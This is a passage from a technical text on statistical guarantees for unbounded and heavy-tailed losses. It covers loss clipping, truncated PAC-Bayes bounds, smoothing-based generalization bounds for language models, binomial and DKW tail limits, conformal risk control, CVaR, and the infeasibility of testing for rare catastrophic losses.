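This largely answers the objection about rare cases when the differences are of limited size. Suppose that a predictor differs from h* by 1 in a fraction q of cases and agrees with it elsewhere, so that r² = q. A sample of 10,000 is likely to miss the difference only if q is about 1 in 10,000 or less. If h* gives the true average target for every input, the predictor's excess risk is also r², so a difference that the sample is likely to miss adds at most about 0.0001 to the risk. But if the predictions can differ by 10,000, a difference of that size in one case out of 100,000 gives an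 excess risk of 1,000, and about 90% of samples still miss it.

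## Clipping the loss, and what the guarantee then covers

An evaluator can clip an unbounded loss at a fixed maximum and then apply the inequalities for bounded losses. The resulting guarantee covers the clipped loss, so the evaluator has to account separately for the part of the original loss above that maximum.

### Four different operations

People use "clipping" and "truncation" for several operations with different consequences. The table shows what each does to a loss of $1 million, with a threshold of $3,300 where the operation uses one.

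| Operation | Effect on a $1 million loss | What a bound for bounded losses then covers |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping the loss | It counts as $3,300 | The average loss, counting at most $3,300 per episode |
| Discarding large losses | It counts as zero | The average loss, counting zero for every episode above $3,300 |
| Redesigning the loss | It can no longer occur, because the evaluator has changed the predictor or the scoring rule | The whole loss of the changed predictor, or under the changed rule |
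| Clipping gradients in training | It still counts as $1 million | Nothing, because the loss is still unbounded |

Discarding losses above a threshold can lower the average when a system gets worse. With a threshold of $3,300, for example, the average falls if a loss rises from $3,000 to $4,000, because the larger loss is discarded. A clipped average never falls when a loss rises, but it ignores how far a loss exceeds the threshold. Suppose system A loses $3,000 in one episode out of 1,000, and system B loses $300,000 in one out of 2,000. Their true average losses are $3 and $150, but their clipped averages are $3 and $1.65, so a learner that minimizes the clipped loss would choose B.

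Gradient clipping acts on the training steps instead of the loss. Stochastic gradient descent updates the predictor's parameters using the gradient of the loss on a few randomly chosen cases, and clipping shortens any gradient that exceeds a threshold. *From Optimization to Generalization under Heavy-Tailed Data* explains that larger datasets are more likely to contain extreme cases that dominate training, which can make ordinary gradient descent worse as the data grow, and that clipping prevents this.

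Gradient clipping does not bound the loss. For example, when a learner fits a single number θ with squared error, the gradient on a case y has size 2|y − θ|. Clipping each case's gradient at 2M gives the same training steps as using a Huber loss that becomes linear at an error of M, which is still unbounded.

### The best threshold when the mean squared loss is limited

Let C be the clipping threshold, and let R_C and R̂_C be the true and sample averages of the clipped loss min(ℓ, C). The true average loss R exceeds R_C by the expected value of the part of each loss above C. To limit that omitted part, start from (ℓ − 2C)² ≥ 0 and rearrange it to

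ℓ − C ≤ ℓ²/(4C)

The omitted part is therefore at most m₂/(4C), where m₂ limits the mean squared loss. Clipping can only reduce the mean squared loss, so Bernstein's inequality applies to the clipped loss with m₂ in place of the variance. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ R̂_C + √(2m₂·ln(1/δ)/n) + C·ln(1/δ)/(3n) + m₂/(4C)

Raising the threshold increases the third term and reduces the fourth. In the running example, the second term is $3.72 at any threshold. The table gives the third and fourth terms, the total margin, and the part that clipping actually omits for the Pareto loss with tail index 3.

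| Threshold C | Ceiling term | Limit on the omitted part | Total margin | Omitted part for the Pareto loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0.02 | $25.00 | $28.70 | $9.62 |
| $1,000 | $0.23 | $2.50 | $6.40 | $0.10 |
| $3,300 | $0.76 | $0.76 | $5.20 | $0.01 |
| $10,000 | $2.30 | $0.25 | $6.30 | under $0.001 |
| $100,000 | $23.00 | $0.03 | $26.80 | under $0.001 |

The best threshold is √(3n·m₂/(4·ln(1/δ))), or about $3,300. At that threshold, clipping removes as much average loss as the bound allows if a system loses $6,600 in one episode out of about 4,360 and nothing otherwise. That system's average loss is $1.52, and clipping removes half of it.

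An evaluator who needs only an upper limit can drop the ceiling term, because the one-sided bound for non-negative losses also applies to the clipped loss. Clipping then adds $0.76 to the unclipped margin of $3.72, for a total of about $4.50, but it keeps an extreme loss in the sample from making the limit very high. If one loss is $316,000 and the other 9,999 are zero, the upper limit is about $35 without clipping and $4.80 with it.

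Clipping also gives a simple two-sided estimate. The ceiling term affects only overestimates, and the omitted part affects only underestimates. With a threshold of about $3,140, the margin is $4.70 in both directions, compared with $3.90 for Catoni's estimator.

If only a lower moment is finite, the same method works with a different threshold. For any p above 1, the omitted part is at most

(1/p)·((p − 1)/p)^(p−1) · mₚ/C^(p−1)

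For p between 1 and 2, a threshold of (mₚ·n/ln(1/δ))^(1/p) gives a margin of order mₚ^(1/p)·(ln(1/δ)/n)^((p−1)/p), which is the best possible rate. For the Pareto loss with tail index 1.8, whose moment of order 1.5 is 1,000, this threshold is about $12,800 and the two-sided margin is about $17.

The evaluator must fix the threshold before looking at the losses, or pay for the choice. Listing 20 candidate thresholds in advance and choosing among them afterwards replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(20/δ), which raises the $3.72 to $4.45. (The split-sample trimmed mean avoids this cost.)

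### Without a moment limit

Clipping still produces a valid bound when the evaluator can't limit any moment of the loss, but the part of the loss above the threshold could be arbitrarily large. In the earlier example, the system has a rare $100 million loss, and its other losses are spread evenly between $0 and $100. About 90% of samples miss the rare loss. For those samples, Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein bound with a threshold of $3,300 gives a margin of about $7, so the evaluator can report that the average clipped loss is at most about $57.

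That report is correct, because the true average of the clipped loss is $50.03. But the true average of the full loss is $1,050, so the evaluator would mislead readers by writing "the average loss is at most $57" and mentioning the threshold only in an appendix.

Sometimes the clipped loss is what matters. If an insurer pays everything above $3,300 in each episode, the operator's own cost is the clipped loss, so the $57 limit applies to the operator's average cost. The insurer then bears an average of about $1,000 per episode and needs its own evidence about how large and frequent those losses are.

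### Truncated PAC-Bayes bounds

Clipping also gives guarantees for predictors that a learning method draws at random. In a PAC-Bayes bound, the learner fixes a distribution over predictors (the prior) before seeing the data, then learns a second distribution (the posterior) from the data. The bound limits the average true loss of predictors drawn from the posterior. It grows with the relative entropy D, which measures how far the posterior is from the prior. If the prior is uniform over 1,000 predictors and the posterior always selects the same one, D is ln 1,000, or about 6.9.

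Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, point out that such a guarantee covers the average predictor and not necessarily the one the learner draws. Someone who deploys a single draw needs a "single-draw" bound, which holds with high probability over both the sample and the draw.

Pierre Alquier proposed the truncation method in his doctoral thesis. He clipped the loss at a threshold, applied a PAC-Bayes bound for bounded losses to the clipped part, and bounded the part above the threshold separately. His threshold of √n gives an error term of order 1/√n even if the loss has many finite moments. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues get their faster rate of n^(−(p−1)/p) from a threshold of (mₚn)^(1/p).

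They then improve the dependence on D by letting the threshold adapt to the data. For the clipped loss, and writing R and R̂_C for averages over the posterior, a simplified form of their bound is

R ≤ γ·ln(γ/(γ − 1))·R̂_C + (p/(p − 1))·mₚ^(1/p)·(γK/n)^((p−1)/p)

where K is 1.1·D plus a term that grows with ln(1/δ) and slowly with n. The learner can choose any γ above 1 after seeing the data. A large γ brings the factor on the sample average close to 1 but enlarges the second term.

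In the running example with D = 10, K is about 28.5. If the clipped sample average is $20, the best γ is about 2.5 and the upper limit is about $42. If the sample average is $80, the limit is above $110, which is more than the $100 the evaluator has already assumed.

A learner with a limit on the mean squared loss can do better without truncation. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* restates a general theorem by Alquier and others that needs only a limit on the average, over the prior, of E[exp(λ(R − R̂))]. For non-negative losses, the inequality behind the one-sided bound limits this average to exp(λ²m₂/(2n)). The theorem then gives

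R ≤ R̂ + (D + ln(1/δ))/λ + λm₂/(2n)

If the learner sets λ in advance for D = 10, the margin is about $5.80, so the upper limits in the two cases are $25.80 and $85.80. Truncation is more useful when the sample average is close to zero and higher moments are finite. For example, if the fourth root of m₄ is $100 and every recorded loss is zero, the truncated bound gives an upper limit of about $1.60.

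Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues state their theorems for discarded losses, but one step in their proof needs correcting. They write the expected discarded loss as the integral of P(ℓ > t) over all t above C, which counts only the part of each loss above C and omits C·P(ℓ > C). For the system that loses $6,600 in one episode out of 4,360, discarding at $3,300 removes $1.52 from the average, while the integral is only $0.76. The final bounds still hold for p up to 2, because the limit they use there is large enough to cover the missing term. For higher p, the simplest repair is to use the clipped average, as in the formula above, which doesn't change the rates.

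Alquier also proposed a truncated loss that, for p = 2, is ℓ − ℓ²/(4C), or zero if that is negative. It never exceeds C, and it leaves out at most m₂/(4C). Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues note that this limit is a quarter of the one for discarding. Ordinary clipping has the same limit, as shown above. Alquier's loss gives a lower sample average, but it decreases once the original loss exceeds 2C, so a system can also reduce it by getting worse.

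### Prediction smoothing for language models

Log loss allows the evaluator to change the predictor, as *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* did by giving a weight of α to a uniform distribution over the V tokens in the vocabulary. The loss on one token then lies in an interval of width

Δ = log₂(1 + (1 − α)V/α)

Smoothing raises the loss on a token by at most −log₂(1 − α), and lowers it on tokens to which the model assigned very low probability. The table gives the values in bits for a vocabulary of 50,000.

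| α | Highest possible loss | Width of the range | Most that smoothing adds to a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 25.6 | 25.6 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 22.3 | 22.2 | 0.014 |
| 0.1 | 18.9 | 18.8 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 16.6 | 15.6 | 1 |

Dividing α by ten widens the range by only about 3.3 bits, so smoothing the model enough to cap its loss reduces its accuracy only slightly. An evaluator can't cap a dollar loss this way.

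To obtain a bound, the evaluator assigns each possible model h a weight P(h) before seeing the data, with larger weights for models that have shorter compressed descriptions. The weights add up to at most 1. Hoeffding's inequality for m independent documents, with the failure probability divided in proportion to the weights, gives

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ·√((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2m))

The model's description includes α, so the evaluator can choose α after training.

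The first results, from 2023, were for a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. The best bound was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for uniform guessing. But getting this bound required training the model in a highly compressible form, which raised its loss on held-out text to 10.53 bits and often made its output ungrammatical. The same architecture trained normally had a held-out loss of 4.35 bits, but its bound was a vacuous 70.76 bits because its description was too long.

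In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) treated tokens instead of documents as the data points. A dataset contains far more tokens than documents, which allows longer descriptions of the model. They also added a small component to the model that chooses α separately for each token. For publicly available LLaMA2 models compressed to about two bits per parameter, they obtained bounds of 4.28 bits for 7 billion parameters and 6.39 bits for 70 billion, compared with 14.97 for uniform guessing. These bounds cover the expected loss when the next token is drawn afresh after each context in the dataset, but not the loss on new contexts.

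*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) reduced the cost of the range further. Let c be the length of the model's description in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) divided by the number of training tokens. In the earlier token-level bound the range is multiplied by roughly √(c/2), and in the newer one by c, with a separate term for how much the loss varies. Apart from that term, the total cost of smoothing and of the ceiling is at most

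c·ln(V/α) − ln(1 − α)

Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives α = c/(1 + c). Substituting this value gives c·ln V + (1 + c)·ln(1 + c) − c·ln c. The paper replaces the last two terms with √(2c), which is simpler but larger.

The paper works through a typical case with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, three bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter, so c is about 1/9. The term c·ln V is then about 1.2 nats and √(2c) is 0.47. Together with smaller terms for the variation in the loss and for compression, these limit the true average loss to about 1.8 nats above the training loss, which is around 2 nats. Uniform guessing gives a loss of about 11 nats. In tests on the Pythia models, the bound improved as the models grew, though the researchers left out the largest model because it failed to compress properly.

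They consider the √(2c) term pessimistic and expect that a better treatment of the unbounded loss could remove it. The exact formula already gives a smaller value, 0.36 nats instead of 0.47 for c = 1/9, and for small c this value shrinks almost in proportion to c. The term for the variation in the loss still shrinks only like √c.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) tightened the bound by shortening the description. A student model generates candidate training texts, and a teacher model trained on real data selects which of them the student learns from. The description records only these selections, which take few bits when the two models largely agree. With 20 training tokens per parameter, the description comes to about one bit per parameter, and the 2025 formula then bounds the gap at about 0.7 nats for a vocabulary of 50,000. For models trained at this ratio, with up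 to about a billion parameters, Qiu and colleagues report better bounds than a hypothetical four-bit compression with no loss of accuracy would give, and their bounds improve as the models grow.

The smoothed model can differ noticeably from the original. In the 2025 example, the best α is 0.1, so a system generating text from the smoothed model would choose one token in ten uniformly at random from the vocabulary. Qiu and colleagues' guarantee covers the smoothed student, not the teacher. Neither guarantee limits the unsmoothed model's true average log loss, which may be infinite.

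### Checking a published bound

What a guarantee covers depends on which loss the theorem bounds, and the word "unbounded" in a title is not enough to identify that loss. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* has a theorem for unbounded losses, but it assumes that each predictor's outputs stay within a known limit, which also limits that predictor's loss. The loss is unbounded only in that no single limit has to hold for all predictors. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a fixed predictor with a heavy-tailed loss.

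The reader should then look for the threshold and how the evaluator chose it. A threshold set to the largest recorded loss is as suspect as a ceiling set that way. For a smoothed language model, α acts as the threshold, and the reader should ask whether anyone would deploy the model with that α.

The guarantee for the clipped loss does not cover losses above the threshold. An evaluator might bound their contribution to the average using a justified moment limit, or an insurer might cover them by contract, but it is possible that nobody does either. In the example with the rare $100 million loss, an honest report would read: "Counting at most $3,300 per episode, the average loss is at most $57, with a failure probability of 0.001. We make no claim about the cost above $3,300."

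## Guaranteeing tail probabilities, quantiles or tail averages instead of the mean

An evaluator who makes no claim about the cost of losses above $3,300 can still bound how often they occur. Whether a loss exceeds a fixed threshold is a 0–1 variable, which has a known range even if the loss does not, so the impossibility theorem for the mean does not apply. Suppose that none of the 10,000 episodes in the running example has a loss above a threshold that the evaluator fixed in advance. With a failure probability of 0.001, the probability that a new episode's loss exceeds the threshold is then at most 0.069%, or about 1 in 1,450.

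### The exact binomial bound

Let q be the true probability that a loss exceeds the threshold t, and K the number of the n recorded losses that do. K has a binomial distribution, and the probability that K is at most k falls as q rises. After observing k exceedances, the evaluator reports the value of q that solves

P(K ≤ k) = δ

This is the Clopper–Pearson upper limit. It falls below the true q only if the observed count is so low that, under the true q, a count that low or lower has probability below δ. The total probability of all such counts is below δ, so the probability that the limit is too low is also below δ.

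With no exceedances, the equation is (1 − q)ⁿ = δ, and the limit is

q = 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/δ)/n

A limit of 0.069% still allows about 690 exceedances in a million new episodes, and the loss in each could be arbitrarily large. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 6.9 million episodes without an exceedance.

In the running example, the limit on the mean squared loss implies that a loss exceeds t with probability at most 10,000/t². For thresholds above about $3,800, this bound is lower than 0.069%. The binomial limit is still useful there because it holds even if the moment assumption is false.

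### All thresholds at once

An evaluator who looks at the losses before choosing a threshold needs a bound that covers every threshold. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality provides one, and Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, use its one-sided form. With probability at least 1 − δ, for δ up to 1/2, every threshold t satisfies

P(ℓ > t) ≤ P̂(ℓ > t) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

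where P̂ is the observed frequency. The margin is 1.86 percentage points in the running example. A band that limits errors in both directions replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ), which gives 1.95 points.

The inequality holds for heavy-tailed losses because it depends only on the order of the losses. We can generate any loss by drawing U uniformly between 0 and 1 and taking the corresponding quantile. The loss is then at most t exactly when U is at most P(ℓ ≤ t), so the largest gap between true and observed frequencies is no larger than for uniform draws. As in the uniform bounds for bounded losses, McDiarmid's inequality limits this gap to its expected value plus √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). The expected value is about 0.63 percentage points for 10,000 cases, but Massart proved in 1990 that the bound holds without this term.

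| Losses above the threshold, out of 10,000 | Exact binomial limit | DKW limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.069% | 1.86% |
| 1 | 0.092% | 1.87% |
| 10 | 0.24% | 1.96% |
| 100 | 1.35% | 2.86% |
| 1,000 | 11.0% | 11.9% |

The DKW margin is the same at every threshold, although the observed frequency of a rare event varies much less than that of a common one. The DKW limit is therefore 27 times the binomial limit when no losses exceed the threshold, but only slightly higher when 10% do.

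### Quantile risk control

The evaluator can also fix a rank in advance instead of a dollar threshold. The (k + 1)-th largest loss lies below a given quantile only if at most k losses reach that quantile, and the binomial distribution limits the probability of this. With 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.001, the second-largest loss is a valid upper limit on the 99.9% quantile, the amount that at most one loss in 1,000 exceeds. With the same sample size and δ, no recorded loss is a valid upper limit on quantiles above about 99.93%, and the DKW inequality gives no limit on quantiles above about 98.1%.

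Snell and colleagues combine the ranks into a bound on the whole distribution. They use the Berk–Jones statistic, which in effect gives every rank its own exact binomial limit. Each limit has the same failure probability, set low enough that all of them hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Even the crude choice of δ/10,000 for each rank would limit the probability that a new loss exceeds the largest observed loss to 0.16%, compared with 1.86% from DKW. To compare m predictors on the same data, they replace δ with δ/m.

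This gives an upper limit on every quantile, and therefore on any weighted average of quantiles. But the mean depends on all the quantiles, including those above 99.93%, for which the method must use a ceiling on the loss. If the ceiling is $100,000, those quantiles alone add at least $69 to the limit on the mean. Snell and colleagues' theorem allows an infinite ceiling, but the limit on the mean is then infinite too.

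One experiment used 500 images to choose the score above which a model reports an object, with a loss between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.05. The upper limit on the 90% quantile of the loss was 0.287 with DKW, 0.179 with Berk–Jones and 0.166 with a single rank chosen for that quantile. The actual quantiles on test images were between 0.13 and 0.15. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) criticizes the method for often overestimating risk.

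### Conformal risk control

Sometimes the evaluator can make a system more cautious until its expected loss is acceptable. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, assume a setting λ for which the loss on any case never increases as λ rises. For example, a model that marks possible tumours in a scan misses fewer tumour pixels as it marks more of the image. They choose the smallest λ that satisfies

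(n·R̂(λ) + B)/(n + 1) ≤ c

where R̂(λ) is the sample average loss at that setting, B is a ceiling on the loss and c is the target. The expected loss on the next case is then at most c, provided that the most cautious setting never loses more than c.

The proof starts with a hypothetical evaluator who also knows the next case's losses and chooses the smallest setting λ′ at which all n + 1 losses average at most c. The cases are exchangeable (their order carries no information), so each is equally likely to be the new one, and the expected loss on the new case at λ′ is at most c. The real evaluator doesn't know the new loss and uses B instead. The resulting setting is at least as cautious as λ′, so the loss is no higher.

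The proof fails if the new loss can exceed B. Suppose the earlier system, with its rare $100 million loss and true average loss of about $1,050, can be turned off, in which case it loses nothing. If the evaluator omits B and sets c = $100, about 90% of samples lead to "on", and the expected loss is about $950. With B = $100 million, the correction B/(n + 1) is about $10,000, which exceeds c, so the evaluator always chooses "off". If the loss has no ceiling, no setting satisfies the condition, and the method returns the most cautious one.

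For a ceiling of $100,000, the correction is only about $10, compared with Hoeffding's margin of $1,950, but the guarantee is weaker because it limits the expected loss averaged over possible samples, not the true average loss of the setting chosen from one sample. With a target of $50 and δ = 0.001, Markov's inequality can only limit that true average loss to $50,000.

When the upper bound on the loss is low, conformal risk control comes close to its target. With 1,000 calibration images of gut polyps and a target of 10% missed pixels, Angelopoulos and colleagues measured an average of 9.87%. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (Bai and Ramdas, 2026) gives a method that can get closer to the target. For image classification with 50 calibration cases and a 15% target, it raised the average loss from 14.21% to 14.95% and reduced the average number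 of labels per prediction from 10.77 to 8.92. It still requires an upper bound on the unseen loss.

### The average of the worst losses

A quantile does not depend on how large the losses above it are. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) does, because it is the average of the worst fraction α of losses. It equals the smallest value, over all thresholds θ, of

θ + E[(ℓ − θ)₊]/α

where (ℓ − θ)₊ is the part of the loss above θ. The smallest value occurs when θ is the 1 − α quantile. For the Pareto loss with tail index 3, the 99% quantile is $268 and the average of the worst 1% is $402.

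CVaR has the same tail problem as the mean because it also averages losses that may be unbounded. The system with the rare $100 million loss has a CVaR of about $100,100 at α = 1%, since the rare loss adds $1,000 to the mean and, after division by α, $100,000 to the CVaR. In the 90% of samples that miss the rare loss, the worst 1% of recorded losses average about $99.50.

An upper bound on the tail average can be far above the actual value. In Snell and colleagues' image experiment, the worst 10% of losses averaged about 0.21, but their best upper bound was 0.42. The DKW bound was 1.0, the highest possible loss.

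With a moment limit, the one-sided bound for the plain average also gives an upper limit on CVaR. For any θ the evaluator fixes in advance, the formula gives at least the true CVaR, and (ℓ − θ)₊ is a non-negative loss whose mean square is at most 10,000, so the bound applies to it. The formula divides the bound's $3.72 margin by α, which makes it $372 at α = 1%. With θ = $268, the upper limit for the Pareto loss is typically about $774, compared with the limit of √(10,000/α), or $1,000, that follows from the moment assumption alone.

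Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, study losses with E[ℓᵖ] at most M for some p between 1 and 2. They state that the sample CVaR exceeds the true CVaR, with probability at most δ, by more than

(2/α) · M^(1/p) · (ln(2/δ)/n)^((p−1)/p)

They also prove a lower bound with the same dependence on α and n. At p = 1.5, reducing α from 10% to 1% therefore requires 1,000 times as many cases to keep the same margin.

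The logarithmic dependence on δ is wrong for the plain sample CVaR. The proof derives a bound that grows like a power of 1/δ, then cites the logarithmic bound as a known result. A counterexample is a system that loses $2.9 million in one episode out of five million and nothing otherwise. It satisfies the assumption with p = 1.5 and M = 1,000, and its true CVaR at α = 1% is about $58. For 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.001, the stated margin is about $1,830. But about 0.2% of samples of that size contain the loss, and their sample CVaR is about $29,000. As with the plain average, this error overstates the risk, so it does not invalidate an upper limit.

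Clipping the losses at (Mn)^(1/p) avoids this problem. Mulumudi and colleagues' bound for choosing a predictor this way has the same rate in n, with an added term for the complexity of the class. But in the same setting the margin is at least $6,500, which makes the bound uninformative because the assumption already limits every predictor's CVaR to about $2,150. The bound becomes informative only above about 280,000 cases.

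### How stable CVaR is

Changing a small fraction ε of the distribution can change CVaR by an amount of order ε^((p−1)/p)/α, even if the new distribution satisfies the same moment bound. At p = 1.5, ε must be eight times smaller to halve this effect. Mulumudi and colleagues prove that the exponent (p−1)/p is the best possible. For data in which a fraction ε of the records is corrupted, they combine clipping with median-of-means and state an error term of the same order in ε. Their algorithm searches a grid of predictors and thresholds, which is practical only in low dimensions.

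The threshold θ can be unstable even when CVaR is stable. Suppose a system loses $1,000 in just under 1% of episodes and nothing otherwise. Its 99% quantile is zero. If the frequency rises to just above 1%, the quantile jumps to $1,000, while CVaR hardly changes.

Mulumudi and colleagues also construct two predictors for which changing one observation reverses the choice by CVaR, with probability at least of order n^(1−p)/(ln n)². The worse predictor does slightly worse on most positive losses but much better on losses between n and 2n, so a single loss in that range can make it look better. Ordinary ERM makes the same mistake, because most losses in the example are zero and CVaR is therefore exactly the mean divided by α. They nevertheless present this as a weakness that choosing by the mean does not share.

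Choosing a predictor by CVaR can also raise the limit on the mean. In Snell and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of labelled images, choosing the predictor with the lowest CVaR limit instead of the lowest mean limit reduced the CVaR limit from 0.664 to 0.627 but raised the mean limit from 0.156 to 0.353.

### Tilted risk

The tilted average of Aminian and colleagues, −ln(E[exp(−gℓ)])/g for g > 0, reduces the influence of large losses, whereas CVaR averages only the largest ones. An event with a small probability q adds at most about q/g to the tilted average, however large the loss.

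In the system with the rare $100 million loss, the other losses are spread evenly between $0 and $100. Its mean loss is about $1,050, but its tilted average at g = 0.01 per dollar is $45.87. Because exp(−gℓ) is bounded, Hoeffding's inequality typically gives an upper limit of about $49 on the tilted average, without any assumption about the tail. Bounding the mean from the tilted average requires a limit on a moment of the loss, and this system's mean squared loss is far too large to give a useful bound.

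Reversing the sign of g gives large losses more weight, but the tilted average is then infinite for every heavy-tailed loss.

The table assumes independent cases from one distribution, although conformal risk control needs only exchangeable ones.

| Statement | What it promises | What it assumes about the loss | What it leaves unsaid about larger losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial limit | How often losses exceed one fixed threshold | Nothing | Their size |
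| DKW band | How often losses exceed every threshold | Nothing | Their size, and whether they are rarer than the margin |
| Quantile limit | An amount that at most a stated fraction of losses exceed | Nothing | How far they exceed it |
| Conformal risk control | An expected loss below a target, averaged over samples | A known ceiling, and a setting that never increases the loss when raised | Anything above the ceiling |
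| CVaR limit | The average of the worst fraction of losses | A ceiling or a moment limit | Whether a few enormous losses dominate that average |
| Tilted average | An average in which a rare loss counts as at most about 1/g | Nothing, unless the evaluator converts it to the mean | Almost everything about rare losses far above 1/g |

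## Catastrophic losses: whether a guarantee on the average can cover them

Suppose the system in the running example could cause a loss of $10 billion, and the evaluator wants to show that this possibility adds at most $1 per episode to the true average loss. The probability of the loss must then be at most 1 in 10 billion per episode. If the loss never occurs in n test episodes, the upper limit on its probability is about ln(1/δ)/n, so with δ = 0.001 the test needs about 69 billion episodes. After 10,000 episodes without the loss, the evaluator can show only that it adds at most $6.9 million per episode.

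In general, to show that a loss of x dollars adds at most c dollars per episode, the evaluator needs a failure-free test of length

n = x·ln(1/δ)/c

The number of episodes required grows in proportion to the size of the loss. Accepting less confidence hardly helps, because even δ = 0.05 requires 30 billion episodes.

### The same arithmetic in engineering

Engineers who build life-critical computers have faced this problem for decades. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. The requirement is reasonable, since it still allows about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

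They assume that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate. An observer with no prior knowledge of the rate, who has seen t₀ hours without a failure, should expect the system to survive another t hours with probability

t₀/(t₀ + t)

The chance of surviving another t₀ hours is therefore one half. To expect a median of 10⁹ hours before the next failure, the observer needs 10⁹ failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years. A strong prior belief can shorten the test, but most of the assurance then comes from the belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who wants a median of a million hours after a test of only 1,000 hours essentially has to believe in that median before the test begins.

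Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a requirement that the probability of failure during a 10-hour mission be at most 10⁻⁹. A system that just meets this requirement runs for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before it fails. Waiting for one failure in testing would take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

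Littlewood and Strigini also examine whether finding and fixing bugs could shorten the wait. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of debugging. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required level, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so each remaining bug takes longer to find. They cite data from large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of operation.

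*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) concludes that demonstrating the reliability of self-driving cars in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, which existing test fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive. The table compares these requirements under the same assumptions, with δ = 0.001 and no failures during the test.

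| Requirement | Failure-free test |
|---|---|
| A $10 billion loss adds at most $1 per episode | 69 billion episodes |
| At most 10⁻⁹ failures per hour | 6.9 billion hours, or 790,000 years |
| Failure probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per 10-hour mission | 69 billion hours, or 7.9 million years |
| At most one death per 100 million miles | 690 million miles |

Butler and Finelli note an exception for systems that act rarely but can run quickly in a test. If a system handles one input a month and testing one input takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing cover as many inputs as 10¹⁰ hours of operation. With 1,000 machines that each simulate an episode in a tenth of a second, 69 billion episodes could be completed in about 80 days. But such a test puts an upper bound on how often the disaster happens in the simulator, and this bound applies to the real system only if the simulator includes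 every route to the disaster and makes each at least as likely as it really is.

Real-world testing requires someone who can bear the loss and repeat the trial. If a disaster would destroy everyone who keeps records, no surviving record will include such a disaster, however probable it was.

### What a moment limit assumes about disasters

Assuming a limit on the mean squared loss gives a one-sided margin of $3.72 after only 10,000 episodes, without these long tests, but it requires assuming more about the disaster than the guarantee was meant to prove. A $10 billion loss with probability q adds 10²⁰·q to the mean squared loss, so a limit of 10,000 requires q to be at most 10⁻¹⁶. That is a million times lower than the 1 in 10 billion that the evaluator set out to show, and establishing it by testing would take 69 quadrillion failure-free episodes.

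If the evaluator instead allows for a disaster probability of 1 in 10 billion, the disaster adds only $1 to the average loss but 10 billion squared dollars to the mean squared loss. With a limit that high on the mean squared loss, the one-sided margin is about $3,700 after 10,000 episodes. It falls to $1 only after about 138 billion episodes, twice as many as the direct test of the probability requires. Limiting the ratio of moments doesn't help either, because the ratio at p = 2 is 100,000 for a system whose only loss is this disaster.

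### When the expected loss is infinite

For some catastrophic risks, the expected loss may not even be finite. Martin Weitzman (2009) proved a result of this kind, which he called the dismal theorem, in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. Let C be future consumption as a multiple of today's, and let Y = ln C. In his model, an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk, so it is worth most to people who have least. The value today of one extra unit that is certain to arrive in the future is then proportional to

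E[C^(−η)] = E[exp(−ηY)]

If Y is Gaussian with known mean μ and standard deviation σ, this equals exp(−ημ + η²σ²/2), which is finite. But people have to infer σ from a limited record, and in Weitzman's analysis their remaining uncertainty about σ² has a power-law tail, which makes the average of exp(η²σ²/2) infinite. The fall in log consumption is therefore heavy-tailed, with no finite exponential moment. More data make the tail thinner, but the average stays infinite after any finite number of observations. When η is above 1, the expected loss of utility is infinite too.

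Weitzman makes the answer finite by limiting how bad the worst outcome can be. The answer then depends on that limit, which reflects how highly society values its own survival.

William Nordhaus (2009) replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* that the theorem holds only under restrictive conditions. The tail must be heavy enough, and the value of extra consumption must grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition implies that society would pay an unlimited amount to remove even a tiny probability of zero consumption, which Nordhaus considers implausible. He accepts that the choice of distribution matters greatly in such analyses.

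Nordhaus's objection is a good reason to reject an infinite answer, but the finite answer can still be very sensitive to the assumed worst case. Suppose η = 2 and the probability that log consumption falls by more than y shrinks like y⁻³. Changing the worst case from a fall to 1% of today's consumption to a fall to 0.01% makes the expected loss from reaching it about 12 times as large. Data from ordinary years can't determine which worst case is right.

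### A ceiling on everything that could be lost

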